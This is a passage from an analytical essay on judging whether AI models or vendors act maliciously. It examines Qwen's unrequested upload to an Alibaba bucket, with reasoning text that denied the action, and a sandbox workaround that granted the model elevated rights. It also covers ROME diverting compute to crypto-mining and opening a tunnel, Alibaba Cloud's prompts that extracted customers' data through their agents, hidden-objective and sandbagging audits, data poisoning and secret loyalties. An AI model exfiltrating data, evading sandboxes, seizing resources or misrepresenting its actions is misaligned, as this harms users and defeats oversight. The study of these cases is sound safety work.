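Three days later the security company Check Point published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), based on 64 replays of its own. The newsletter writer Wes (2026) summarises the findings in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. Check Point gave the model everything up to and including the test string and let it fill in the destination. The 64 completions named 52 different hosts, some of which looked like local machines or weren't valid addresses. With that many hosts, none can have appeared in more than 13 completions, or about 20%. A model trained to send data to one address in this situation would probably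 have named it far more often.

Check Point also started some replays earlier, at the point where the model checks which transfer tools are available. Swapping the order of two tool names changed how often the model then wrote a curl network command. A planted behaviour could be this sensitive to wording too, but this result looks more like a model continuing whatever text it has been given.

These replays can't show how often the model would try an upload on its own, as Check Point acknowledges. The probability that matters to a user has two parts:

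P(unrequested upload to Alibaba) = P(model starts an unrequested upload) × P(it names an Alibaba host, once it has started)

The replays measure only the last term, which is how often the model names a particular host once it has started an upload. Suppose the model starts an unrequested upload once in 100,000 calls and then names an Alibaba host one time in five. One call in 500,000 would produce an upload to Alibaba, compared with one in five replays that start halfway through the command. Quoting the replay figure as the risk of running the model would overstate that risk by a factor of 100,000. The varied destinations don't prove that the model is safe either, because an unrequested upload to a random host is still unauthorised.

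### A leftover from training, or a test of the rule

Critics most often explained the upload as a leftover from training. Developers train agents on huge numbers of practice tasks in sandboxes, and Alibaba would naturally run many of these on its own cloud. A model that had practised saving files to Alibaba buckets might occasionally do the same in the wrong place. Cohere itself names this as a possibility. Franzen quotes a developer, Eugene Cheah, who asked whether a future Cohere model would deserve the same suspicion if it wrote code pointing back to Cohere's training environment.

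Others, including a security specialist called Kostas, suggested that the model was imitating an attack so that it could check its rule against the resulting logs. Kostas said the behaviour was "not necessarily" malicious. Imitating an attack would fit the subject of the task, but the rule was supposed to detect a download followed by execution, and the model attempted an upload. A harmless test also wouldn't need a storage bucket in Beijing. The training explanation seems better, partly because it also accounts for the invented conversation, which is hard to explain as part of any plan.

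In a separate offline test, the model tried to create a temporary disk in memory without administrator rights. When the sandbox refused, it used a Linux feature to give itself those rights inside a private area of the system. This is worrying in an agent, but the model sent no data anywhere and no outsider would have benefited. It suggests that the model keeps looking for ways around obstacles, which could lead to many kinds of unauthorised actions that nobody planned.

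### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

A similar but more serious incident had already happened inside Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team that included Alibaba researchers, describes the training of ROME, an agent that writes and runs software. The team learned of a problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal networks and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

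The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. But the alerts recurred across training runs, and their times matched episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted processors meant for its training to mining. In one case it had also opened a tunnel, a connection that can bypass a firewall, from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. It had not been asked to mine or open tunnels in any of its tasks.

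The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. An agent trained this way may acquire computing power or network access as a side effect, even when the task doesn't require it. It may also have learned the pattern from text, since the web has many reports of hacked servers mining cryptocurrency.

The evidence that ROME did something harmful is stronger than the evidence about Qwen, because a firewall repeatedly recorded the behaviour and the agent used the processors. But there is less reason to suspect that a person intended the harm, because the main victim was the developer, which was paying for the computers. An outsider can't completely rule out that someone slipped mining instructions into the training tasks, since the published account is short and comes from the team itself. However,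 a company has little reason to invent a story in which it loses control of its own agent.

Accidental behaviour can show several of the usual signs of a crime. If a customer had downloaded ROME and found the same mining on its own servers, it might well have accused Alibaba of theft. Mining usually benefits whoever owns the account that receives the coins, and a tunnel to an outside address looks like the work of an intruder.

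### Signs that somebody meant it

Five kinds of evidence could help to show that a person intended a model's harmful behaviour. The table applies them to Qwen's upload attempt.

| Evidence | What would point to intent | What is known about Qwen | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples written to teach unrequested uploads | No outside examination of the data has been reported | Unknown |
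| Fixed destination | The same address nearly every time | 52 hosts in 64 replays | Points away from intent |
| Beneficiary | Someone who controls the address and gains from the data | Alibaba runs the cloud service, but the bucket's owner is unknown | Weak |
| Narrow trigger | A condition that reliably sets off the upload | No trigger found, and a clean second run | Points away from intent |
| Concealment | Steps to hide the upload, or training to deny it | Reasoning text that contradicted a plainly visible command | Ambiguous |

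Suspicion of Alibaba rests mostly on who would have received the file. The destination was an Alibaba Cloud bucket, but anyone can rent one, so the address alone doesn't identify the recipient. When VentureBeat queried the bucket after Cohere's announcement, the server reported that it didn't exist. It may have existed at the time of the test, since an owner can delete a bucket in seconds, but if nobody controlled it, it would have been useless for collecting data.

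The Alibaba address is evidence of intent only to the extent that it is more likely if somebody planted the behaviour than if it came from training. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 1% chance, before considering the address, that somebody planted the upload, and that a planted upload would go to an Alibaba host 90% of the time. An accidental upload would go to one 45% of the time, because the model trained on Alibaba's cloud. The address then doubles the odds, and the chance that the upload was planted rises from 1% to about 2%. The 90% figure may be too high, since a careful spy would avoid an address that points to the developer.

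Concealment is the hardest kind of evidence to grade. A person who says they won't touch the files and then copies them is probably lying. But a language model's reasoning text and its commands are both output, and nothing guarantees that the reasoning determines the commands. As Cohere writes, "A reasoning trace is not a security boundary." A mismatch between the two is a good reason to monitor an agent's commands and not just its stated plans, but it doesn't show that anybody trained the model to mislead.

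A clever saboteur could avoid leaving most of this evidence, for example by varying the destination, so the grades don't prove Alibaba innocent. But they do show that the only positive evidence that the upload was a backdoor is an unrequested command and a suggestive address. Wes similarly judges that the evidence supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor", but would still withhold broad authority from the model until someone has investigated further.

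Cornelißen advises blocking all outgoing connections except those a task needs, and recording every command an agent issues, including blocked ones. These precautions apply whether or not the harmful behaviour was intended. Someone who runs the model only as a chatbot, with no tools or network access, faces no immediate danger from this behaviour, because the model cannot upload anything.

### When the company admits it

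Five weeks after Cohere's post, another part of Alibaba gave a much clearer example of intent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer's AI agent was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool when, after about an hour of normal use, some requests returned 7,153 bytes of English text addressed to the agent. In that text, the agent was asked for the computer's login name, the developer's email address for code changes, the address of the project's code, and its own instructions and tools, none of which had anything to do with the requests.

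The developer found that the text appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifying string, and that slight changes to the string produced ordinary errors instead. The connection had a valid Alibaba Cloud certificate, so the text almost certainly came from the service and not from an intruder. The developer ran these checks on one machine, and another user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. But Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent such prompts, described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop.

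| Evidence | Qwen's upload attempt | Alibaba Cloud's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Varied in replays | An address given in the prompt |
| Beneficiary | Unknown | Alibaba Cloud, by its own account |
| Trigger | None found | The tool's exact identifying string |
| Concealment | Contradictory reasoning text | Addressed to the agent, not its user |
| Admission | None by 27 October | Yes |

People wrote the text and the company has acknowledged it, so there is no need to infer intent from a model's behaviour. Its purpose is still disputed. Alibaba Cloud says it wanted to separate suspicious traffic from ordinary use and would have used the details only for security. That may be true, but the company attributed the text to a high rate of requests, and the developer got the same text in reply to a single request. Even a sincere security purpose wouldn't give the company permission to collect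 a customer's details through the customer's own agent. Someone can therefore intend an unauthorised act without intending harm. Nothing so far shows that any agent sent the information.

The December admission makes a deliberate upload slightly more believable, because it suggests that somebody at Alibaba thought this sort of collection was acceptable. It doesn't confirm the October suspicion, even though both concern Alibaba and data leaving a user's machine. The prompts came from a cloud service that staff can change whenever they like, so they provide no evidence about what anyone put into Qwen's training.

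### Audits for hidden objectives

Most of the missing evidence about Qwen is inside Alibaba. An exercise at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives some idea of how much it helps to have access to such evidence.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a goal that it would not readily reveal. Developers often train models using a reward model, a separate program that scores answers. The researchers gave their model invented documents describing errors in such programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models.

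Four teams that didn't know the model's objective had three days to find it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and examining its internal features. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed.

This result fits the idea that access matters, but four teams is a very small sample. If exactly one team was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, it would be the team without access a quarter of the time. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The teams also knew there was something to find, which made their search easier in one respect than an audit of an ordinary model, where the auditor doesn't know when to stop looking.

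In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later gave the same model to an AI investigator instead of human teams. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the rate rose to 42%. These rates are useful because automated audits are easy enough to repeat, but anyone relying on a single investigation would usually have wrongly concluded that the model had no hidden objective.

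In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team from the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations tested a harder situation, in which some models had no hidden behaviour. One group prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed worse under certain conditions, and another group could not reliably tell these from the honest ones. Audits that relied only on a model's answers also failed to detect Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty. But the AuditBench results suggest that access to the weights helps only if the auditor has a good way to use it.

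Finding a hidden objective in a model doesn't by itself show what any person wanted. ROME's mining, for example, served none of its developers' purposes. In the Anthropic exercise, the training data were better evidence of what people wanted than anything in the model's behaviour, because the data included invented documents about reward models and chocolate that someone must have written deliberately.

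Outsiders who investigate Qwen have its weights but not its training data, and none of Anthropic's four teams was in that position. If these outsiders could search the data for the Beijing address, they might find it in old logs from practice tasks, next to many other buckets and ordinary files, which would strongly support the innocent explanation. If they instead found hundreds of examples in which an agent finished an unrelated task by uploading a file there, with reasoning text that denied using any tools, they would naturally ask next who wrote those examples.

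## Disclosure and consent

Outsiders can rarely find out who wrote a model's training examples, but they can check what its publisher told users. This suggests a simpler test: call a model malicious if someone has hidden what it does from its users, whatever its answers contain. The test is attractive in political disputes because people who disagree about whether an answer is biased may still agree on whether the developer told anyone about it. The US order on "woke AI" already works partly this way, since it allows partisan judgements that users can readily find out about.

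### One shopping assistant in four versions

Suppose an online shop uses a model to advise customers on kitchen appliances. An even-handed model would recommend products from one manufacturer, Alder, in 20% of its answers. The shop's model recommends them in 60% of its answers to paying customers, a slant of 40 percentage points. The four versions of this case differ only in what people know about the slant.

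In the first version, a label above the chat window says that the assistant favours Alder. Customers can discount its advice, as they would with a salesperson in a branded store, or shop elsewhere. The advice is worse than an even-handed assistant's, but few people would call the model malicious.

Without the label, customers no longer agree to the slant, but anyone who looks for it can find it. A tester who asks 20 questions will typically get about 12 recommendations for Alder, and an even-handed assistant would give that many in only about one in 10,000 tests. We can infer little about the maker from the missing label, because the maker may not know about the slant. Alder may have published more product pages than its rivals, and the model may have learned the slant from them. An obvious slant can also make users wary. In November 2025 Grok said that Elon Musk was better at resurrection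 than Jesus Christ, which led Uren to wonder about its other answers where Musk's interests are at stake.

In the third version, the assistant favours Alder only when the customer has a payment card on file. A tester without a card sees Alder recommended about four times in 20, the same as with an even-handed assistant. The trigger therefore defeats the shop's checks, as the election-week trigger defeated the library's. An innocent cause is also less likely, because a model wouldn't normally learn to check for payment cards from product pages.

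Finally, a suspicious customer asks the maker whether the assistant favours Alder, and the maker, who planted the trigger, says no. The weights haven't changed, so customers get the same advice and every technical test gives the same result. The denial changes only the evidence about the maker, who has now lied and can't blame carelessness. If the maker knew nothing about the trigger, the same denial would be an honest mistake.

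Customers lose most of their ability to protect themselves when the trigger appears, and the maker is most clearly to blame after the denial. But the advice is equally bad in both versions, so the degree of concealment doesn't measure the harm. A lie about kettles may count as consumer deception, but that doesn't make the assistant comparable to a password stealer.

### PoisonGPT and Grok

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe editing GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to spread misinformation on one task while performing as before on others. The edited model credited a Soviet cosmonaut with the first Moon landing. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. In 2023 their company, Mithril Security, uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, with one letter missing. According to the AI Incident Database, the company warned on the model's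 page that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but it did not disclose that the model had been edited to spread disinformation.

The proposal works fairly well here. A wrong answer about the Moon landing involves no theft, and PoisonGPT would have been a harmless demonstration if its page had described it fully. Perplexity also changed another developer's model when it made R1 1776, but it announced the changes. PoisonGPT shows that a disclosure can be true and still fail. Everything its page reportedly told users was correct, but the page left out the one fact that would have changed their decision to use the model.

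Mithril's deception seems better described as "unauthorised" than "malicious". Huynh and Hardouin call their work "purely educational", and they published an account of it themselves. Companies often hire security testers to deceive their staff, but those testers have the company's permission, and Mithril had none from the people who might download its model.

Nobody told users about the change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 either, but they soon noticed its effects because Grok brought up "white genocide" in conversations about baseball. If the new instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, many users would have taken the answers for ordinary opinions. The proposal doesn't specify whether an attempt to hide a slant still matters if users notice it anyway.

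The verdict also depends on whether xAI told the truth. If someone changed the prompt without authorisation, as xAI said, that person deceived the company as well as its users. If xAI had approved the change, its explanation would be a false denial, as in the last version of the shopping assistant. Grok's answers would be the same in both cases. xAI then published Grok's instructions, which helps users only if Grok receives the same text.

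### A hidden marker in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which can read files and run commands on a developer's computer. In mid-2026 a Reddit user revealed that it was secretly marking some of the requests it sent. Thereallo (2026) found the mechanism by inspecting an installed copy and describes it in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*.

Claude Code marked requests only when someone had set it to reach the model through an address other than Anthropic's own. It checked whether the computer used a mainland Chinese time zone, whether the address was on a list of Chinese companies, resellers and other gateways, and whether the address contained the name of a Chinese AI lab. It recorded the results as tiny punctuation changes in a date line sent with the user's request. With three yes-or-no results, the marker carried at most three bits of information.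 The program stored the lists in scrambled form, and The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that the release notes didn't mention the check.

On 8 July 2026 China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code. The warning, reproduced in Yicai's *工信部发布防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026), says a built-in monitoring mechanism can send sensitive information, including a user's region and identity markers, to a remote server without the user's consent. The database called the danger serious and told organisations to uninstall versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 or upgrade to a version without the backdoor code. Alibaba had already banned its employees from using Claude Code at work, according to The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026).

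Before the warning, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic's Claude Code team had explained the marker as "an experiment we launched in March", The Decoder reports. It was meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). He said the team had since built stronger protections, had been meaning to take the marker down, and would remove it in the next day's release. After the warning, Anthropic added that people in China were never supposed to be using the product, according to *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026).

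Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) noted on 7 July that Anthropic had not published a detailed account. It also suggested that US export restrictions imposed on 12 June may have prompted the marker, but they can't have if the experiment began in March.

The Chinese ministry's warning was correct that users had not consented. The term "identity markers" is less accurate because the three results don't name anyone, though the code Thereallo published shows that the same block of text can include the user's email address. The ministry also had a political reason to emphasize the discovery. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US House committees were investigating American companies' use of Chinese models at the time.

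Anthropic's reply about China doesn't answer the complaint. A company can refuse to serve a country and still owe its users an honest description of its software. The marker could also affect people outside China, such as a developer in Berlin who connected through a listed gateway.

Two critics did not call the marker malicious. Thereallo wrote that it was "not a malicious feature" but that Anthropic should have been open about it. The Chinese antivirus company Antiy also examined the program. In *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, Antiy finds insufficient evidence of spyware or code theft and prefers the term "backdoor risk". Antiy could not check what Anthropic's servers did with the marker. Antiy is otherwise very hostile to Anthropic in the report, accusing it of serving American hegemony, which makes Antiy's restraint on this point more credible.

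The word "backdoor" fits in one sense, because the program changed its behaviour when a particular condition was present. But readers of a security warning would probably take it to mean that an outsider could get into their computer, and nobody has shown that the marker allowed this. The marker was deliberately and thoroughly hidden, but the known harm was small. Calling it malicious for the concealment alone seems too harsh.

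Anthropic could reasonably argue that resellers would have removed any marker they knew about. Thereallo says a serious reseller could easily have got around the marker, so it mostly exposed ordinary developers with unusual setups. Anthropic could also have announced that it checked for resellers without explaining how.

Another of its hidden signals was announced in this way. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes a watermark that Anthropic adds to Claude's text to comply with EU law. Readers can't see the watermark, but they can know it exists. The table compares both signals with the prompts that Alibaba Cloud sent to customers' AI agents.

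| Hidden signal | What it could reveal | Announced beforehand | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's marker | Chinese time zone, listed gateway, Chinese AI lab | No | Stopping resellers and distillation |
| Alibaba Cloud's prompts | Login name, email address, project address, the agent's instructions and tools | No | Stopping automated abuse |
| Claude's watermark | That Claude generated the text | Yes | Complying with EU law |

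Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud gave similar reasons for hiding their signals from customers. A standard based only on concealment would treat the two alike, but one based on harm would judge Alibaba Cloud's prompts more severely because they asked for much more.

### Propaganda the developer didn't choose

A developer can't disclose a slant it doesn't know about, such as one its model picked up from the Pravda network's pages. The danger seems smaller than NewsGuard's early figure of 33% suggested, since chatbots supported false claims in only 5% of answers in a later test. Even 5% overstates the risk in everyday use, because the researchers based every question on Kremlin disinformation, and most people ask chatbots about other things.

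When a chatbot cites a Pravda site, as some did in that test, the citation is a modest form of disclosure, because users can see the source and decide whether to trust it. A model that learned the same claim in training would normally give no source, and both the user and the developer might be unaware of where it came from.

The network's operators may well be acting maliciously, but that doesn't mean the model is malicious or that its developer has deceived anyone. But a developer that has read DFRLab's findings about Common Crawl and still trains on the network's pages does so by choice, and its customers could reasonably expect it to tell them.

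### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty covertly serves one person or group. Davidson and colleagues' *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) says such loyalties could help a small group seize power. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes them as the most sophisticated of three ways to subvert a model, the others being systematic ideological bias and basic backdoors. Its example of a basic backdoor is a model that recognises US government code from the context and adds subtle vulnerabilities to it. Ideological bias is easier to detect because it doesn't lie dormant during testing, although it can be hard to remove.

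Secret loyalties combine features of slants and backdoors. Suppose the shopping assistant is secretly loyal to Alder, and the shop also uses it to choose suppliers and write contracts. The assistant might word a contract so that only Alder qualifies, then mention a rival's late deliveries but not Alder's. These actions need no code word and have no fixed payload. Each one looks like an ordinary slant or a careless mistake, and the only link between them is that Alder always benefits.

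Concealment matters more for loyalties than in most other cases, because open loyalty is normal. People expect a bank's chatbot to promote the bank's accounts and a lawyer to take the client's side. But the content of the loyalty matters too. A model that helped a politician plan a coup would be dangerous however clearly its maker disclosed the loyalty.

Customers have little chance of finding a secret loyalty themselves. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to encourage violence that would benefit one politician. They then tried several ways of auditing the models from the outside, at five levels of knowledge and access. Auditors did better when they knew which politician would benefit, but detection rates remained low overall. Checking the training data, however, reliably identified the poisoned examples.

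This helps a developer that wants to catch a saboteur, but it doesn't help customers when the developer planted the loyalty itself, because they rarely see the training data and have to rely on what the developer tells them.

### A notice doesn't excuse theft

One objection to the proposal is that a model can do serious harm even when its publisher discloses the behaviour. For example, the accounting firm's model would still steal passwords if page 40 of its licence truthfully described the leak.

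Disclosure matters largely because it makes consent possible, but consent also requires that people notice and understand what they are agreeing to, have a real chance to refuse, and have the authority to agree. The accounting firm could knowingly let a security tester take the firm's own passwords, but reading the licence wouldn't give it the right to hand its clients' tax records to a stranger.

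A model can therefore be malicious even if nothing about it is concealed, and the Claude Code marker suggests that a concealed feature isn't always malicious. Concealment is still useful evidence of malice, because people often hide a feature when they expect others to object to it.

### Leans that nobody has listed

Another objection is that no developer can list every lean in its model. Testing 1,000 topics in ten languages for five kinds of user would mean checking 50,000 combinations, and the next update could change the results. If any undisclosed lean counted as concealment, all models would be classed as malicious.

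Disclosure rules should distinguish known design choices from unknown side effects. A developer knows what it wrote in the system prompt, what it told its raters to reward and which subjects it trained the model to refuse. It can describe all of these without testing 50,000 combinations, but it can't describe an unmeasured lean that came from web text. The unlabelled shopping assistant is therefore a case of concealment if Alder paid for the slant, but not if the slant came from product pages without the maker's knowledge.

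The maker may later discover a side effect it didn't know about. Suppose it finds in March that its assistant recommends Alder 60% of the time, tells nobody and releases the assistant in June. Nobody planned the slant, but the maker has chosen to hide it. Similarly, DeepSeek may not have known that R1 wrote less secure code for Tibetan customers, but it could hardly claim ignorance after CrowdStrike published its results.

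It can be hard to tell whether a company chose a model's slant or caused it by accident. The company may, for example, tell its raters to reward "responsible" answers without realising that this will favour one party. It can still publish the instruction so that others can look for effects it did not foresee.

A more serious problem is that this rule rewards developers for not testing, because a developer that never tests for brand preference can always say it didn't know. Buyers can reduce this incentive by asking which tests the developer ran and treating a missing test as a reason for caution. If the maker of the shopping assistant admits that it never checked for brand preference, the shop can test the assistant with its own 20 questions. These won't reveal a slant that depends on a payment card, but whoever deliberately planted that trigger knows about it and can't excuse leaving it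 out by saying that it's impossible to list every lean.

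## Criminal law, consumer law and free speech

Courts can punish the maker of a model that leaks data or secretly promotes a product only if a law covers that conduct. Computer crime laws mostly cover interfering with computers and taking data from them, while consumer law covers misleading customers. In the United States, the Constitution also limits the government's power to restrict opinions.

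### What four computer crime laws require

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), as published on govinfo, makes it an offence to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally cause damage to a computer without authorisation. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer* (2019), refers to impaired integrity or availability instead of "damage", because the word's everyday meaning is broader and could confuse jurors.

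The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has separate offences for gaining unauthorised access to data (section 1), impairing a computer (section 3) and supplying tools for either (section 3A). The Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, and the European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU* require states to create offences, including one for tools, but don't punish anyone directly.

| Law | Act | Mental state | Harm |
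|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, damage offence | Transmitting a program, information, code or command | Knowing transmission, and intent to cause damage | Impaired integrity or availability |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Any unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, plus intent or recklessness about impairment | None need result |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Making, adapting or supplying an article | Intent that someone use it for an offence or, for suppliers, belief that this is likely | None need result |
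| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Making or distributing a device, such as a program, designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Intent that someone use it for such a crime | None need result |
| Directive 2013/40, Article 7 | Making or distributing a computer programme designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Intent that someone use it for such a crime | None need result, but states may exempt minor cases |

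The treaty and the directive also cover passwords and access codes. The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but thought the offence would then be almost impossible to prove. They also rejected covering every tool and relying on the owner's intent alone. Prosecutors therefore have to prove both the tool's main purpose and the person's intent. Tools made for authorised security testing are exempt.

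### A file that steals passwords

The person who uploaded the fake Privacy Filter would be fairly easy to prosecute, if the police could find them. The script's main purpose was to take other people's passwords, so it fits all three tools offences. The uploader's conduct also fits the UK access offence, which covers causing a computer to copy or output data without permission. The uploader didn't need to have a particular victim in mind, because the intent can relate to any computer.

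The CFAA's damage offence fits less well because its definition of damage, unlike NIST's definition of malicious code, leaves out confidentiality. A thief who copies a password leaves the original intact. Prosecutors could still argue that installing the thief's program altered the computer, or they could charge the separate CFAA offence of obtaining information through unauthorised access. The node-ipc release that overwrote files is a much clearer example of damage.

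### A leak trained into the weights

In the accounting firm's case, one person may have trained the model to leak passwords and another may have sent the email with the code word. The sender got the firm's computer to output data they had no right to see, which fits the UK access offence. The trainer could be guilty of supplying an article for use in that offence, which carries up to two years in prison. The UK act defines an article to include "any program or data held in electronic form", so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that the weights are a program.

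American prosecutors could also avoid that question, since the CFAA covers the transmission of "information". They would again have difficulty proving damage, because a leak doesn't obviously damage anything. They could instead charge unauthorised access, or a CFAA offence of accessing a computer with intent to defraud and obtaining something of value.

The EU directive fits this case less well than the UK act. Its access offence requires someone to get past a security measure, but the accounting firm had willingly connected the model to its files. Its offences of interfering with data and systems require alteration, loss or disruption. The best fit may be illegal interception, which, according to the directive's preamble, can include obtaining the content of communications through "access and use of the information systems". The directive sets only minimum rules, so a member state's own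 law may cover the leak more clearly.

The word "primarily" could also be a problem. The firm's model almost always drafts ordinary letters, and the Council of Europe's report says the word will usually exclude tools with both lawful and unlawful uses. A prosecutor could answer that the treaty and the directive cover tools "designed or adapted" for crime, and that this model was adapted only to leak passwords. That argument is good when the model is an altered copy of somebody else's, but it is harder to make against a developer that trained its own model to do useful work and also included a trigger.

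If the leak was an accident, the developer has probably committed none of these offences. Even the UK offence that can be committed recklessly requires a person to know that their act is unauthorised. Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing would therefore not be a crime if the behaviour was left over from training and nobody at Alibaba knew about it.

### Whether weights are a program

The EU tools offence covers a "computer programme", so a court applying it would have to decide whether a model's weights, which are learned numbers, count as one. The Council of Europe defines a program as a set of instructions that a computer can execute to achieve the intended result. Weights determine what the computer does with its input, although they are not written as instructions.

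British judges have disagreed in a patent case about whether a neural network is a computer program. A company had applied for a patent on a system that uses a neural network to recommend music and other media, and the law excludes "programs for computers" as such from patents. According to Mondaq's *Emotional Perception*, the High Court held in 2023 that a neural network is not a computer program, but the Court of Appeal held that the network's weights and biases are a program.

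The UK Supreme Court settled the patent question in February 2026, in *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026). The five judges unanimously held that a neural network is a program, because it is a set of instructions for manipulating data to produce a desired result. This is close to the Council of Europe's definition. The judges still allowed the company's appeal, because its system also used computer hardware and so was not a program "as such".

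A criminal court in the EU wouldn't have to follow this ruling, which interprets a patent treaty. A defendant could also point out that the Supreme Court was describing a whole network, including the operations that use the weights. A safetensors file doesn't contain those operations, which other software supplies.

The tools offence in the European Union's later law on payment fraud, *Directive (EU) 2019/713 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), covers "computer data or any other means". A defendant could also argue that lawmakers would have used similar words in 2013 if they had wanted to cover data. Weights with a planted trigger probably should count as a program, since their creator trained them to make a computer do something specific. But courts generally avoid stretching criminal offences to cover new cases, so a conviction would be far from certain.

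### Praise for a government

The model that flatters a government is the hardest to prosecute under all four laws. Under the CFAA, a prosecutor would have to argue that a biased answer impairs the integrity of information. But the user's existing files are unchanged, and the answer is new text that the user asked for. The user also chose to run the model, so its maker can plausibly say the user authorised it to answer.

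The UK's wording is slightly broader, because section 3 also covers impairing the "reliability" of data held in a computer. If the library saved its chatbot's false answers in a public database, the database would become less reliable. But the developer would still have to do something to a computer without permission, and know at the time that they lacked permission. The same requirement limits section 3ZA, which covers serious damage to a country's national security and can carry a life sentence. Publishing a slanted model that people choose to download is not an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, even if a minister believes that foreign propaganda damages national security.

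A slant can be the result of a crime. If an intruder broke into the library's server and changed the chatbot's instructions so that it praised one party, the intruder would have altered data without permission. It wouldn't matter which party benefited or whether the new answers were more accurate. If someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, as the company said, that person might have committed an offence, depending on what their job allowed them to change. If xAI approved the change, there was no unauthorised act.

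Text planted on the web is a harder case. Someone who publishes 250 poisoned documents never accesses the developer's computers, because the developer's own software collects them. A prosecutor could still argue that the poisoner caused the developer to damage its own model, since the CFAA covers a person who "causes" a transmission and the UK act covers causing an act to be done. The argument is much weaker against the Pravda network, because getting readers to believe a false claim about Ukraine, or chatbots to repeat it, is not the same as making a computer malfunction.

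### Prosecutions

US prosecutors charged a California man who, according to the Justice Department, posted a program online that was supposed to generate AI art but contained a malicious file. The file gave him access to the computers of people who installed the program. He used the login details of one of them, a Disney employee, to download about 1.1 terabytes of company data. In 2025 he agreed to plead guilty to obtaining information through unauthorised access and threatening to damage a computer. He had hidden the malicious file in ordinary software, so the case didn't test whether the law covers model weights.

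In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued a former intern in civil court for 8 million yuan, alleging that the intern had deliberately interfered with the training of its models.

It is unclear whether any prosecutor has brought criminal charges over a model artifact. Official statistics may not help, since the EU directive requires member states to count prosecutions and convictions by offence, not by the kind of file involved. Prosecutors also need an identified person to charge, and hosting sites can remove a malicious model without learning who uploaded it.

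### Deception under US consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead customers.
2. The customers are behaving reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices.

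The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so the act is much easier to apply to a slanted model than the computer crime laws are. If the maker of the shopping assistant advertises impartial advice, but the assistant recommends Alder in 60% of its answers, the advertisement is probably deceptive even if the slant came from product pages. Failing to disclose a paid arrangement with Alder could also be deceptive, because customers would probably give the advice less weight if they knew about it.

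The FTC has already used the act against a claim about bias. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of saying without adequate evidence that its software was free of racial and gender bias. The company settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable testing. The complaint was about what IntelliVision had told customers, so a competitor with equally biased software but honest advertisements would not have faced the same complaint.

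A political slant would be harder to pursue in this way. A developer that promises only a "helpful assistant" has said nothing about politics, and the FTC would have to show that reasonable customers expected neutrality and cared about it when choosing the product. A promise of "balanced" answers is also hard to disprove without an agreed baseline, though a promise that a model never refuses questions about 1989 would be much easier to test.

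The act's separate ban on unfair practices covers some harm even without a misleading statement. The injury must be substantial, customers must be unable to reasonably avoid it, and the practice's benefits to customers or competition must not outweigh it. A hidden password leak easily meets these conditions, so the model's publisher might still be liable even if page 40 of the licence truthfully disclosed the leak. A flattering description of a government would rarely cause the kind of injury the FTC normally looks for, such as lost money or a health risk.

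### The EU's ban on manipulation

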